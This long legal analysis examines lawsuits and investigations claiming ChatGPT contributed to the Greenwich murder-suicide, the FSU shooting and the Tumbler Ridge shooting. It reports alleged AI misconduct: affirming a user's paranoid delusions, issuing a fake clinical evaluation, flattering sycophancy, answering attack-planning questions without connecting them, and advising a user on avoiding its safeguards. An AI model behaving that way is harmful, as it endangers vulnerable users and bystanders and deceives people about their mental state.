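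There is a reasonable case that the danger to others was foreseeable. People sometimes attack those they believe are persecuting them, and a chatbot that confirms the belief removes a reason to hold back. If OpenAI did instruct the model to stay engaged when conversations involved "imminent real-world harm", its staff had evidently considered danger outside the chat. OpenAI can answer that more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week by August 2025, that hardly any of them killed anyone, and that the public chats contain no threat against Adams. The first two points show that killings were rare, but a rare harm can still be foreseeable. The third is stronger, though the full chat history could weaken it if it became available.

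Failure to warn is an awkward claim for a bystander because manufacturers normally warn the people who buy or use a product. A warning on Soelberg's screen would have helped Adams only if he had taken it seriously, and the chatbot was telling him that he was sane. A public warning might have reached her, but she would also have needed to know how he was using ChatGPT. The design claim does not have this problem, because a chatbot that questioned his beliefs could have protected her without her knowing about it.

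### The suit by Soelberg's own estate

Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued eighteen days after the bank did.

| | Adams estate | Soelberg estate |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | First County Bank, executor | Emily Lyons, administrator |
| Filed | 11 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court (state) | Northern District of California (federal) |
| Main question | Did ChatGPT contribute to the killing? | Did ChatGPT contribute to the suicide? |
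| Defendants | OpenAI companies, Altman, Microsoft, unnamed employees and investors | OpenAI companies, Altman, unnamed employees and investors |
| Lawyers | Edelson PC | Hagens Berman |

Her complaint contains some of the most damaging quotations. When Soelberg asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation, it produced what looked like a medical report, with a "Delusion Risk Score" of "near zero" and a closing line that read in part, "He believes he is being watched. He is." In another exchange, it told him that of a thousand people walking down a street, only he would stop, recognise a piece of surveillance equipment and connect it to a divine command.

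The false evaluation may be the strongest piece of evidence in either case. Chail's companion also told him that he was not mad, but it did so in the role of a girlfriend, whereas Soelberg asked for a clinical opinion and received something that resembled one. Lyons accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence.

Most of the design defects she lists concern protection of the user. They include the chatbot's acceptance of false premises, its failure to recognise signs of paranoid psychosis, and features meant to keep him engaged. But she also lists the lack of any automatic cut-off for conversations that put identified third parties at risk, so his estate is arguing, in part, that ChatGPT should have done more to protect the woman he killed.

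On 10 March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit. It called the two actions parallel (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*) and argued that running both would waste court resources and produce piecemeal, duplicative litigation (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*, 2026). Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of forum shopping, meaning choosing a court for tactical advantage, and of seeking to recover twice for the same events. The motion relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, under which a federal court may give way to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances.

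Lyons replied on 25 March that the suits were not parallel. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg agreed on 13 April because, as described earlier, a different victim could change the answers. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, which was enough to refuse a pause. He also wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law by treating the doctrine as if it required courts to defer, when it only permits them to. He was not worried about duplication, which he considered common, and noted that federal courts often handle negligence and product-liability claims about new technology.

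Hagens Berman describes the result as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but the motion concerned only which court should hear the dispute. The firm now names William H. Orrick as the judge, so the case seems to have been reassigned since April.

### When user and victim blame the same words

*Elmore* also involved a user and a bystander suing over the same defect, and the court let both claims proceed. The Soelberg and Adams claims are also legally compatible, because ChatGPT could have harmed Soelberg by worsening his illness and harmed his mother by making him dangerous to her.

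Although Soelberg killed Adams, her estate has good reason to present him as a victim of the chatbot, because the more responsible he looks, the less responsible OpenAI looks. A California jury can generally assign part of the fault to someone nobody has sued, and a negligent defendant then pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for the loss of a relative's companionship. OpenAI could therefore benefit from blaming Soelberg in both courts. In response, the two estates need to prove much the same thing, that he would not have come to see his mother as a mortal threat without ChatGPT.

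Erik Soelberg is both Adams's grandson and her killer's son. In a statement quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft face suit over woman's murder by ChatGPT-using son* (2025), he blamed ChatGPT for promoting "my father's darkest delusions" and isolating his father from the real world.

One estate could still win while the other lost. A jury could side with only Soelberg's estate if it found that OpenAI had reason to expect suicides among vulnerable users but not a homicide. It could side with only Adams's if it accepted that ChatGPT turned Soelberg against his mother but concluded that he killed himself because he had just killed her. The double-recovery argument also looks weak, because each estate seeks compensation mainly for a different death, even if some of the money might eventually reach the same relatives.

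Both complaints say that ChatGPT failed to serve Soelberg's welfare and that his mother died as a further consequence. A chatbot that doubted the printer theory would have been better for both of them, without setting her interests against his. The automatic cut-off might have protected Adams, but ending the conversation could also have left a suicidal man without the one source of advice he still trusted, unless something directed him to other help.

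This account is based only on the known conversations. If Soelberg told ChatGPT in an unpublished chat that he intended to hurt his mother, and it went along with him, it also disregarded a clear danger to someone else.

### The missing chats and the coordinated proceeding

The full chat history, which the complaint alleges OpenAI declined to hand over, is therefore important to both sides. Jay Edelson, the estate's lead lawyer, told Courthouse News that the logs "promise to document" how AI has helped people to target others. They might, but they might also contain warnings, or advice to see a doctor, that Soelberg left out of his videos.

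Adams had no account, so her executor has to get the chats from OpenAI or from someone with access to Soelberg's account. Parties to a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from each other before trial, a process called discovery. If one side refuses, the other can ask the judge to order it to hand them over.

For a time, the coordination of the California cases prevented that last step. In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven suits petitioned for one judge to handle their cases together with the Raine family's. A notice that the court received on 2 January 2026 added Adams's case to those eight. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank, both clients of Edelson PC, opposed it.

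Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) does not record why the two plaintiffs objected, though delay would have been an obvious concern. Murphy stayed every case until a coordination judge was in place. During the stay, nobody could file a discovery motion or continue a challenge to a complaint. The parties still had to discuss existing discovery disputes in good faith, but the estate could not ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the logs.

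The arguments for coordination apply only partly to Adams's case. The petitioners wrote that their eight cases all involved GPT-4o and shared allegations about its memory, sycophancy, humanlike mannerisms and constant availability. Adams's estate makes several of the same allegations, so it would want many of the same documents and witnesses. But the original eight cases were all about harm to users, so none required a court to decide what OpenAI owed to someone who had never used the product.

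Coordination does not have to obscure that question, because it puts one judge in charge of the cases without requiring them to be tried together. The petitioners relied on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, a California appeal decision about some 600 breast-implant suits, in which the court noted that the coordinating judge could separate out cases with unique features. First County Bank could ask for its case to be separated in the same way.

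Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen suits in the group, while the order lists twelve. The difference may be a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the petitioners had added to an updated list. Murphy left it out because he had no information that the required notice had been properly given.

Five weeks after Murphy's order, OpenAI cited the newly coordinated state cases as a reason to halt Lyons's federal suit. Seeborg refused, so OpenAI has to defend itself over the same conversations in two courts, and either could be the first to obtain the full logs.

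The Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, has since centralised the state cases in San Francisco as JCCP 5431, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent several of the plaintiffs. OpenAI's liability was still undecided in late 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on the families' cases there. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused either death in Greenwich.

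## The Florida State University shooting suits

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire in and around the student union at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. He killed Robert Morales, the university's 57-year-old dining coordinator, and Tiru Chabba, a 45-year-old executive at the catering company Aramark who was visiting the campus. Five other people recovered from gunshot wounds, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports six injured.

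Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. He has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. His trial, planned for October 2026, will now begin on 8 June 2027 because the defence still has many issues to work through, including his mental state, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. In May, Ikner's lawyer told the court that the chatbot conversations and the state's investigation of OpenAI were complicating the case, but the judge disagreed that it was complicated, according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026).

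Adams's estate has had to rely on the chats that Soelberg chose to publish. Much more is known about Ikner's chats, because the local State Attorney's office gave journalists at the Florida Phoenix, a news site, more than 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT, dating back to March 2024. The journalists' report, which Orlando Weekly carried, helps readers check the plaintiffs' allegations.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, filed the first suit in federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), names eleven OpenAI companies and Ikner himself. Two survivors then brought *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, which leave out Ikner and add Sam Altman. A third survivor, Reese Gourley, had sued by late August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Lawyers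 for Morales's family said in April that they planned to sue too, and they probably have, since Mathur-Ashton wrote in November of claims by victims' "families".

Joshi makes two allegations that need different evidence: that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and that it answered Ikner's questions one at a time without connecting them.

### Whether ChatGPT encouraged the attack

According to the complaint, ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" Ikner's delusions, endorsed his view that he was sane, and helped convince him that change can require violence. Most of the supporting detail describes a friendly chatbot that flattered him, helped with his homework and workouts, gave him dating advice and chatted about shooting games. The complaint says he came to trust it, and that this apparent friendship "appears to have emboldened him".

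ChatGPT does not approve of an attack in any of the exchanges quoted in the complaint, and the Florida Phoenix did not report any such approval. According to the complaint, the chatbot provided "what he viewed as encouragement", which leaves open whether anyone else would have seen it that way. Chail's Replika companion, by contrast, explicitly told him that his plan was wise.

The published exchanges also offer little evidence of delusions. In them, Ikner is lonely, suicidal and drawn to fascism. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that he asked what the point of life was when everybody saw him as a bug, and that ChatGPT tried to console him. The night before the shooting, he told it that God had given up on him. These messages show despair, but nothing like Soelberg's settled belief in a conspiracy. Psychiatric evidence of delusions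 may emerge at trial if the defence relies on his mental state.

The complaint also concedes that ChatGPT confirmed some of Ikner's symptoms of depression and advised him to see a therapist. But he asked about suicide many times, and the chatbot gave him a crisis line only twice. Otherwise it replied with statistics or descriptions of how suicide affects other people.

Some of the remaining messages could still support Joshi's claim. For example, nearly a year before the shooting, Ikner asked whether Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, might have been right. The Phoenix published the question but not the chatbot's reply.

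### Answering without connecting

The second accusation has much better support. Over several months, Ikner discussed earlier school shootings, terrorism and political violence with ChatGPT. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and it identified them and explained how they worked. On the morning of the attack, it answered his questions about how much news coverage shootings receive, whether one at FSU would attract it, how the country would react, when the student union was busiest, and how to operate the guns. He sent his last question three minutes before the shooting began.

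The complaint alleges that these conversations together would have led "any thinking human" to see that Ikner was planning to hurt people, and that either ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" or OpenAI never designed it to do so. The accusation doesn't depend on the chatbot's tone or on how Ikner understood it, and it would apply even if each answer were accurate.

OpenAI can reply that Ikner apparently never stated a plan. The Inquirer wrote that police accuse him of discussing an intention to harm others, but the published exchanges consist of questions. People ask about school shootings for many reasons, often because one has just been in the news. Over thirteen months, Ikner's questions about violence appeared among thousands of messages about essays, haircuts and his weight. It would have been hard to identify a future gunman from the earlier questions. The final morning is different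 because he asked about publicity, crowds and firearms within two and a half hours and named his own university.

ChatGPT's ability to connect Ikner's messages depended partly on whether he asked those last questions in one conversation. A model normally works from the whole current chat, up to a limit, but from only part of what the user said in earlier ones. The complaint argues that ChatGPT did remember earlier chats, because a few days before the shooting it recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian.

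The Phoenix found a similar lapse that was unrelated to the shooting. Ikner told the chatbot that he was talking online to a 15-year-old girl and asked if this was legal, and it told him that it was not. Months later, it helped him word a request for intimate pictures from a girlfriend, apparently the same girl.

If ChatGPT encouraged the attack, it failed Ikner as well as the people he is accused of shooting, which would make this a single-principal failure like the one alleged in the Soelberg case. Answering his questions looks more like a multi-principal failure, because ChatGPT was following his instructions and the people at risk were bystanders. But he was suicidal and now faces a possible death sentence, so the answers are very unlikely to have been good for him.

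### The information was public

In its first public defence, OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave factual answers using "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet". Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, added that the chatbot did not encourage or promote harmful activity. WFSU's *Family of FSU shooting victim files lawsuit naming gunman and OpenAI* (2026) includes the full statement.

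This defence bears on both breach and causation. A company may be acting reasonably when it supplies a fact that can be found in any library. And if Ikner could easily have found the fact elsewhere, he would presumably have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The causation argument is strong for some of the answers, because a student at the university could see for himself when the student union was full, and manufacturers publish instructions for their guns.

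Joshi argues in her complaint that ChatGPT did more than retrieve facts, because it tailored them to the person asking. For instance, it recognised the user's particular weapons from his photographs. The Phoenix reports that, after answering a question about ammunition, the chatbot also asked what he planned to use it for, so that it could recommend a suitable gun or cartridge. This fits her argument, because an offer of further help goes beyond a "factual response", even if all the facts involved were public.

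Amy Willbanks, one of Joshi's lawyers, made a more basic objection. She said a person who knew about Ikner's interests and state of mind would have "escalated it to another human". The public-information defence doesn't really answer this. Ikner had revealed things about himself to the chatbot that he had not given to any website or library book, and her complaint is that nothing in the system reacted to them.

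Her argument has its own difficulty with causation, because a reviewer would have had to see the chats, understand them and get the police to act before noon. If only the chats from the final morning were alarming enough, there were at most two and a half hours to do this. Whether OpenAI had any duty to alert the police is the main issue in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

The complaint also addresses a possible defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. According to the complaint, the protection does not apply because ChatGPT composes its own replies, which means OpenAI helps to create the content. This seems right for most of the exchanges, in which ChatGPT wrote new text for Ikner. OpenAI does not appear to have made section 230 a main part of its defence.

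### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

According to Curley's (2026) *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss Joshi's suit. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

How persuasive this is depends on what OpenAI had to foresee. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), Florida's Supreme Court held that a duty of care arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others. A court deciding whether a duty exists considers the general kind of danger, so Joshi does not need to show at this step that anyone at OpenAI could have predicted an attack by Ikner. It may be enough that OpenAI could foresee that some users would seek help with violence. The particular injury matters later, when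 the court considers proximate cause.

A company ordinarily knows things through its staff, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's chats before the shooting. OpenAI says it learned of the attack in late April, found an account that seemed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police. It did not answer the Phoenix's questions about how its reporting system worked. If no employee had seen the chats, Joshi has to argue that a reasonable company would have had a system that brought them to someone's attention. Her case would be much stronger if an automated check had flagged the account and nobody had followed it up.

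Her complaint also alleges that OpenAI took on a special duty by declaring that it would develop AI for the benefit of "all of humanity". This argument is weaker. Courts sometimes hold people to a protective task they volunteered for, but usually because someone relied on the promise or because the volunteer did the task badly and made things worse. A mission statement is too general to resemble either situation.

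As evidence that OpenAI was careless, the complaint emphasizes an update to GPT-4o that cannot have affected Ikner's chats, because OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting. OpenAI withdrew the update because it flattered users excessively, and admitted that expert testers had found the model "slightly off". The complaint's allegation that staff warned about GPT-4o's engaging style in 2024 would be more useful, if Joshi can prove it.

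### The gunman's own choice

OpenAI's October argument about the criminal use of factual information, which Field reported, is based on the idea that the gunman's decision to kill breaks the causal connection between ChatGPT's answers and the deaths.

Florida courts do not apply that idea automatically. In *Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car* (1977), Avis had left a car unattended with the keys in it, in an area where thefts were common. A thief took the car and injured another driver. The Florida Supreme Court let her sue Avis because the company might have foreseen that a thief would take the car and crash it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp.* (1997), the same court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a visibly drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. In both cases, the business had to take care because of the risk that someone would commit such a crime.

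As in the Adams case, the argument about free choice therefore depends largely on foreseeability. *Kitchen* is the more helpful case for Joshi, since it involved a deliberate shooting, but the facts differ considerably. K-Mart supplied the weapon, and its employee could see the buyer's condition. Ikner allegedly took the guns from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, and no OpenAI employee dealt with him. Joshi would have to persuade the court that Ikner's messages were equivalent to visible drunkenness, and that information can be dangerous in the way a rifle is.

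Joshi must also connect the answers to her husband's death. According to her complaint, Ikner's last question just before the attack was about the shotgun, which then failed to fire, so he used a handgun instead. That exchange may therefore have contributed nothing to the killings. But ChatGPT had also explained the handgun, and Florida's Attorney General alleges in the state's own suit that it did so "minutes before" the shooting. In the Phoenix's account of the log, the last question was also about the shotgun.

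Blaming Ikner may also reduce the damages OpenAI pays by less than blaming Soelberg could in California. In *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997), which arose from a shooting in a Wal-Mart car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that negligent businesses could not reduce their share of the damages by blaming the criminal they should have guarded against. The legislature changed this rule for property owners in 2023, but the plaintiffs are not suing OpenAI as a property owner.

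### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product mainly threatens the strict-liability claims. The negligence claims could proceed even if the court accepted that argument, because a service provider can also be negligent.

Joshi argues in her complaint that ChatGPT is a product, and points out that OpenAI's own website calls it one. She adds that the company markets the software to the general public, that people download it and use it through an icon on a device, and that every copy is the same. This last point is in tension with her allegation that ChatGPT gave Ikner "particularized" help based on what it had learned about him, but she could reply that the software is uniform and only the conversations differ.

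The best precedent for the plaintiffs is Judge Anne Conway's ruling of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Character.AI suicide case. According to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026), she held that the app could count as a product and that its makers owed a duty sufficient to support a negligence claim. But she treated the app as a product only so far as the harm came from defects in the app itself, not from the ideas or expression in the conversations.

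The distinction helps some of the FSU allegations and hurts others. The lack of any system for passing worrying conversations to a human reviewer looks like a defect in the app, and a tendency to end answers with offers of more help probably does too. But the claim that ChatGPT gave Ikner dangerous information is about the content of its replies, and courts have generally refused to treat content as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), for example, two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that product-liability law did not cover the book's contents.

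### Free speech

The First Amendment limits both civil damages and criminal penalties for speech. By mid-October 2026, Joshi was arguing that OpenAI could not use the amendment as a defense, according to Capriel's (2026) *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Character Technologies had tried the same defence in *Garcia*. Courthouse News reported that the company compared the suit to failed claims that an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons had led to suicides. According to Mondaq, the company argued both that it could assert its users' right to receive speech and that the chatbot's output was itself speech.

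Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the defendants had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression. She therefore let the case continue. AP reported that she had rejected the argument "at least for now", which is more accurate than the title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), which makes the ruling sound final.

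Conway sits in Orlando, in a different federal district, and the court in Tallahassee does not have to follow her ruling. No higher court has reviewed her reasoning, because in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal the question immediately, and the case later settled. The person who died was also the chatbot's user, so Conway did not have to consider a stranger's claim or another person's crime.

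OpenAI's speech argument is in some respects stronger than Character Technologies'. Factual answers about guns, crime and the news resemble what encyclopedias and newspapers print, and readers have a strong claim to receive them. If the court treats ChatGPT's answers as protected speech, Joshi will have difficulty recovering damages for the answers themselves. The closest precedent that helps Joshi is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to assist criminals.

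The claim about failing to notice a pattern is less vulnerable to this defence. A duty to have someone review alarming conversations would not restrict what ChatGPT can say, though it could make users warier of asking questions. This theory depends less than Joshi's others on whether ChatGPT is a product or a speaker, so it may be the most likely to survive a motion to dismiss. The causation problem would still make it hard to win at trial.

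No court had ruled on any of this by late November 2026. OpenAI's September motion concerned Joshi's suit. In its November motion against the amended complaints in the other suits, OpenAI argues that established law does not recognise their claims, according to Mathur-Ashton.

### Florida's criminal investigation

On 21 April 2026, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors had first reviewed the chat logs to see whether ChatGPT had aided or abetted the shooting. They then subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies and training materials on threats to harm others and its policies on reporting crimes.

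Uthmeier said at his press conference that ChatGPT had advised Ikner on when and where he would meet the most people. The exchange quoted in Joshi's complaint is less damning, because Ikner named the student union himself and asked only when it was busy. The complaint also quotes Uthmeier as saying that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person.

Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime as a principal, meaning that the state can punish them as if they had committed it. To convict on this basis, a jury must find that the accused consciously intended the crime to take place, and that they said or did something that was meant to help or encourage it and actually did help or encourage it.

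On the published evidence, even a person who had given Ikner the same answers would probably not have been guilty. A gun-shop assistant who explains a safety catch to a future murderer is not guilty of murder unless he wants the killing to happen, and suspecting that something is wrong is not enough.

To convict a company, the state would normally have to prove that an employee or officer had the required intent. Nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting or knew that one was coming. The state could instead charge manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires a reckless disregard for life but no intention to kill. The subpoenaed policies might show whether managers knew of the danger and chose to ignore it. Prosecutors would still need to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this recklessness caused the deaths.

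The investigation was still open on 1 June 2026, according to the Florida Attorney General. No charges against OpenAI appear to have followed.

### The state's civil suit

Uthmeier also filed the state's civil complaint against OpenAI and Altman that day. Most of the complaint concerns users, especially children, and advertising that allegedly misled them about ChatGPT's safety. A few paragraphs deal with people who were not users.

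They describe the FSU shooting and the deaths in 2026 of Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon, two graduate students at the University of South Florida. The Florida Attorney General alleges that someone "plotted" those two killings with ChatGPT's help. But the questions the complaint lists are mainly about concealing a crime, and help with a cover-up, though serious, does not cause the death.

The account of Ikner's chats also adds little independent evidence. State prosecutors had reviewed the logs, but the civil complaint mostly cites Joshi's complaint for their contents.

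The state's legal position is quite different from Joshi's. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* lists ten claims, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety. A nuisance claim suits harm to bystanders better than the claims about misleading advertising do, because nothing OpenAI told its customers deceived Chabba. The state can also ask a court to order changes that protect everyone, without first proving what OpenAI owed to a particular victim.

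So far the two sides have mainly argued about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July because one claim relies on a federal rule about children's data. The state asked to have it sent back to state court, and Judge Aileen Cannon had not ruled as of August. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported that on 28 September Uthmeier asked for an order stopping OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by outsiders, and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The ban on offering it to minors would not have affected Ikner, who was twenty.

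## The Tumbler Ridge school shooting suits

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her eleven-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then took two guns to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

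OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar's chats before the shooting, which, as far as the public record shows, was not the case with Phoenix Ikner's. In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI closed her ChatGPT account, considered whether to tell the police about her conversations, and decided not to. The suits are mainly about that decision.

### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI admits the outline of these events. It closed Van Rootselaar's account for breaking its rules on violent content, but concluded that the conversations did not meet its threshold for reporting them to police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

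In April 2026 Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Although Altman apologized, he did not concede in the letter that the law required OpenAI to alert law enforcement.

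The two sides disagree about how OpenAI reached its decision. The plaintiffs allege that a specialist safety team read the flagged conversations, concluded that Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat to real people, and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that leadership overruled the team. The complaints filed in September also blame Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose department handles public relations and politics. They allege, only "on information and belief", that he or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it.

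Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. He said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no role. But the remarks Bond quoted do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral, which matters more to the negligence claim. If they recommended one and a manager refused without good reason, the manager's department makes little difference to that claim. Lehane's alleged role matters mainly to punitive damages, because a jury would judge a company more harshly for protecting its image than for making an honest mistake.

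| Event | What OpenAI admits | What the plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's response to the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, June 2025 | It became aware of concerning conversations | Its automated system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" | No public dispute over the flag |
| Decision on a police referral | It considered one and decided against it | Safety staff recommended one and leadership overruled them | The case did not meet the threshold; Lehane was not involved |
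| Closure, June 2025 | It closed the account and did not tell the police | The closure was an inadequate response | It followed its own rules |
| Second account | Van Rootselaar opened one | OpenAI failed to act on it | It did not know of the account until after the attack |

Both sides could be right about the threat. OpenAI's stated test was an "imminent and credible" risk, and its staff, who assessed the threat eight months before the attack, may have thought it was credible but not imminent. If so, the dispute would be about whether a reasonable company would have waited for signs of an imminent attack before calling the police.

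### What the chats are said to contain

In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones reported that, in conversations with Van Rootselaar, ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a gun would be in a classroom and had advised her on avoiding its safeguards. In November, the magazine reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and had later advised her on improving it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

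OpenAI has told the court that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). This is compatible with the Mother Jones reports, since she could have discussed a classroom without naming the school. The province and the local school district say the full record contains more than 29,000 messages. Their count may include the chatbot's replies or cover a longer period.

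The company also says her use fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. It presumably wants to show that ChatGPT mattered little to her by the time of the attack. However, the earlier average combines months before and after the June closure, so it doesn't show how much she used each account. A few messages could also have done more harm than hundreds of others.

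The dates of the worst exchanges matter more. If the classroom conversation happened before the June review, the staff who read her chats may have seen it, and the decision not to call the police would be much harder to defend. If it was on the second account, OpenAI can say nobody at the company knew about it. The advice on avoiding safeguards would hurt OpenAI in either case, because it relied on those safeguards to find users like her.

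### Forty-one suits

Edelson PC, which also represents Suzanne Adams's estate, filed the first seven suits on 29 April 2026 in federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are families of people killed or injured, and one suit is on behalf of Maya Gebala, a twelve-year-old who survived with catastrophic injuries. The claims are negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Edelson PC (2026). The product claims concern GPT-4o, which Gebala's lawyers say OpenAI built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts.

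On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school during the attack also sued, including students, teachers and a principal. Many are probably claiming for psychological harm, which courts compensate less readily than physical injury. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

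British Columbia filed its own suit in California that autumn, alleging negligence and unsafe design. It wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other things. The province may find proximate cause harder to prove than the families, because the cost of a building is a more remote consequence of an unreported threat than a child's injury is. Eby's government has since lost an election. Niki Sharma, the departing attorney general, publicly asked the incoming Conservative premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the suit.

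By November, with the school district also suing, there were 41 suits before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley.

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of two different wrongs, negligence and aiding and abetting. For negligence, they do not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew an attack was coming, but they must show that the company owed them a duty of care.

A claim of aiding and abetting treats OpenAI as a participant in the shooting. Under California law, someone who helps another person commit an intentional wrong is generally liable if they knew about the wrong and gave substantial assistance or encouragement. The plaintiffs would not need to establish that OpenAI had a special duty to protect them, but they would have to prove that it knew about the wrong rather than that it was careless.

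Staying silent is not normally assistance, so the failure to call the police cannot support this claim alone. The plaintiffs have to connect the help ChatGPT gave with what OpenAI's staff knew, and the dates make this difficult. Before June 2025, ChatGPT answered Van Rootselaar's questions, but no employee is known to have read them. OpenAI closed the account after staff read them. ChatGPT answered her again through the second account, but OpenAI says it didn't know that account existed. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that someone at OpenAI did know, or a ruling that a company knows whatever its software has processed.

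In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a comparable claim under a federal anti-terrorism law. Relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub alleged that social media companies knew Islamic State used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The court held that this did not amount to knowingly helping with the attack. ChatGPT allegedly wrote answers that encouraged and advised Van Rootselaar, whereas the social media companies hosted other people's messages. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs therefore have a better argument than the *Taamneh* plaintiffs that the attacker received help, but they still have difficulty showing that the help was given knowingly.

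### The general rule and the exception for psychotherapists

Negligence law usually imposes no duty to control another person or to warn the people he might hurt, because courts distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. If someone overhears a stranger in a bar planning an assault and does nothing, he may have behaved badly, but the victim can't sue him.

The main exception is that a defendant may have a duty to act if he has a special relationship with the dangerous person, as a jailer has with a prisoner, or with the potential victim, as a school has with its pupils. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that plaintiffs who sue over a failure to protect them must first establish such a relationship or some other recognised source of a duty. It is not enough to show that the harm was foreseeable and easy to prevent.

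The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police, who let him go after he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. Her parents argued that somebody should have warned her or confined him, as Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*.

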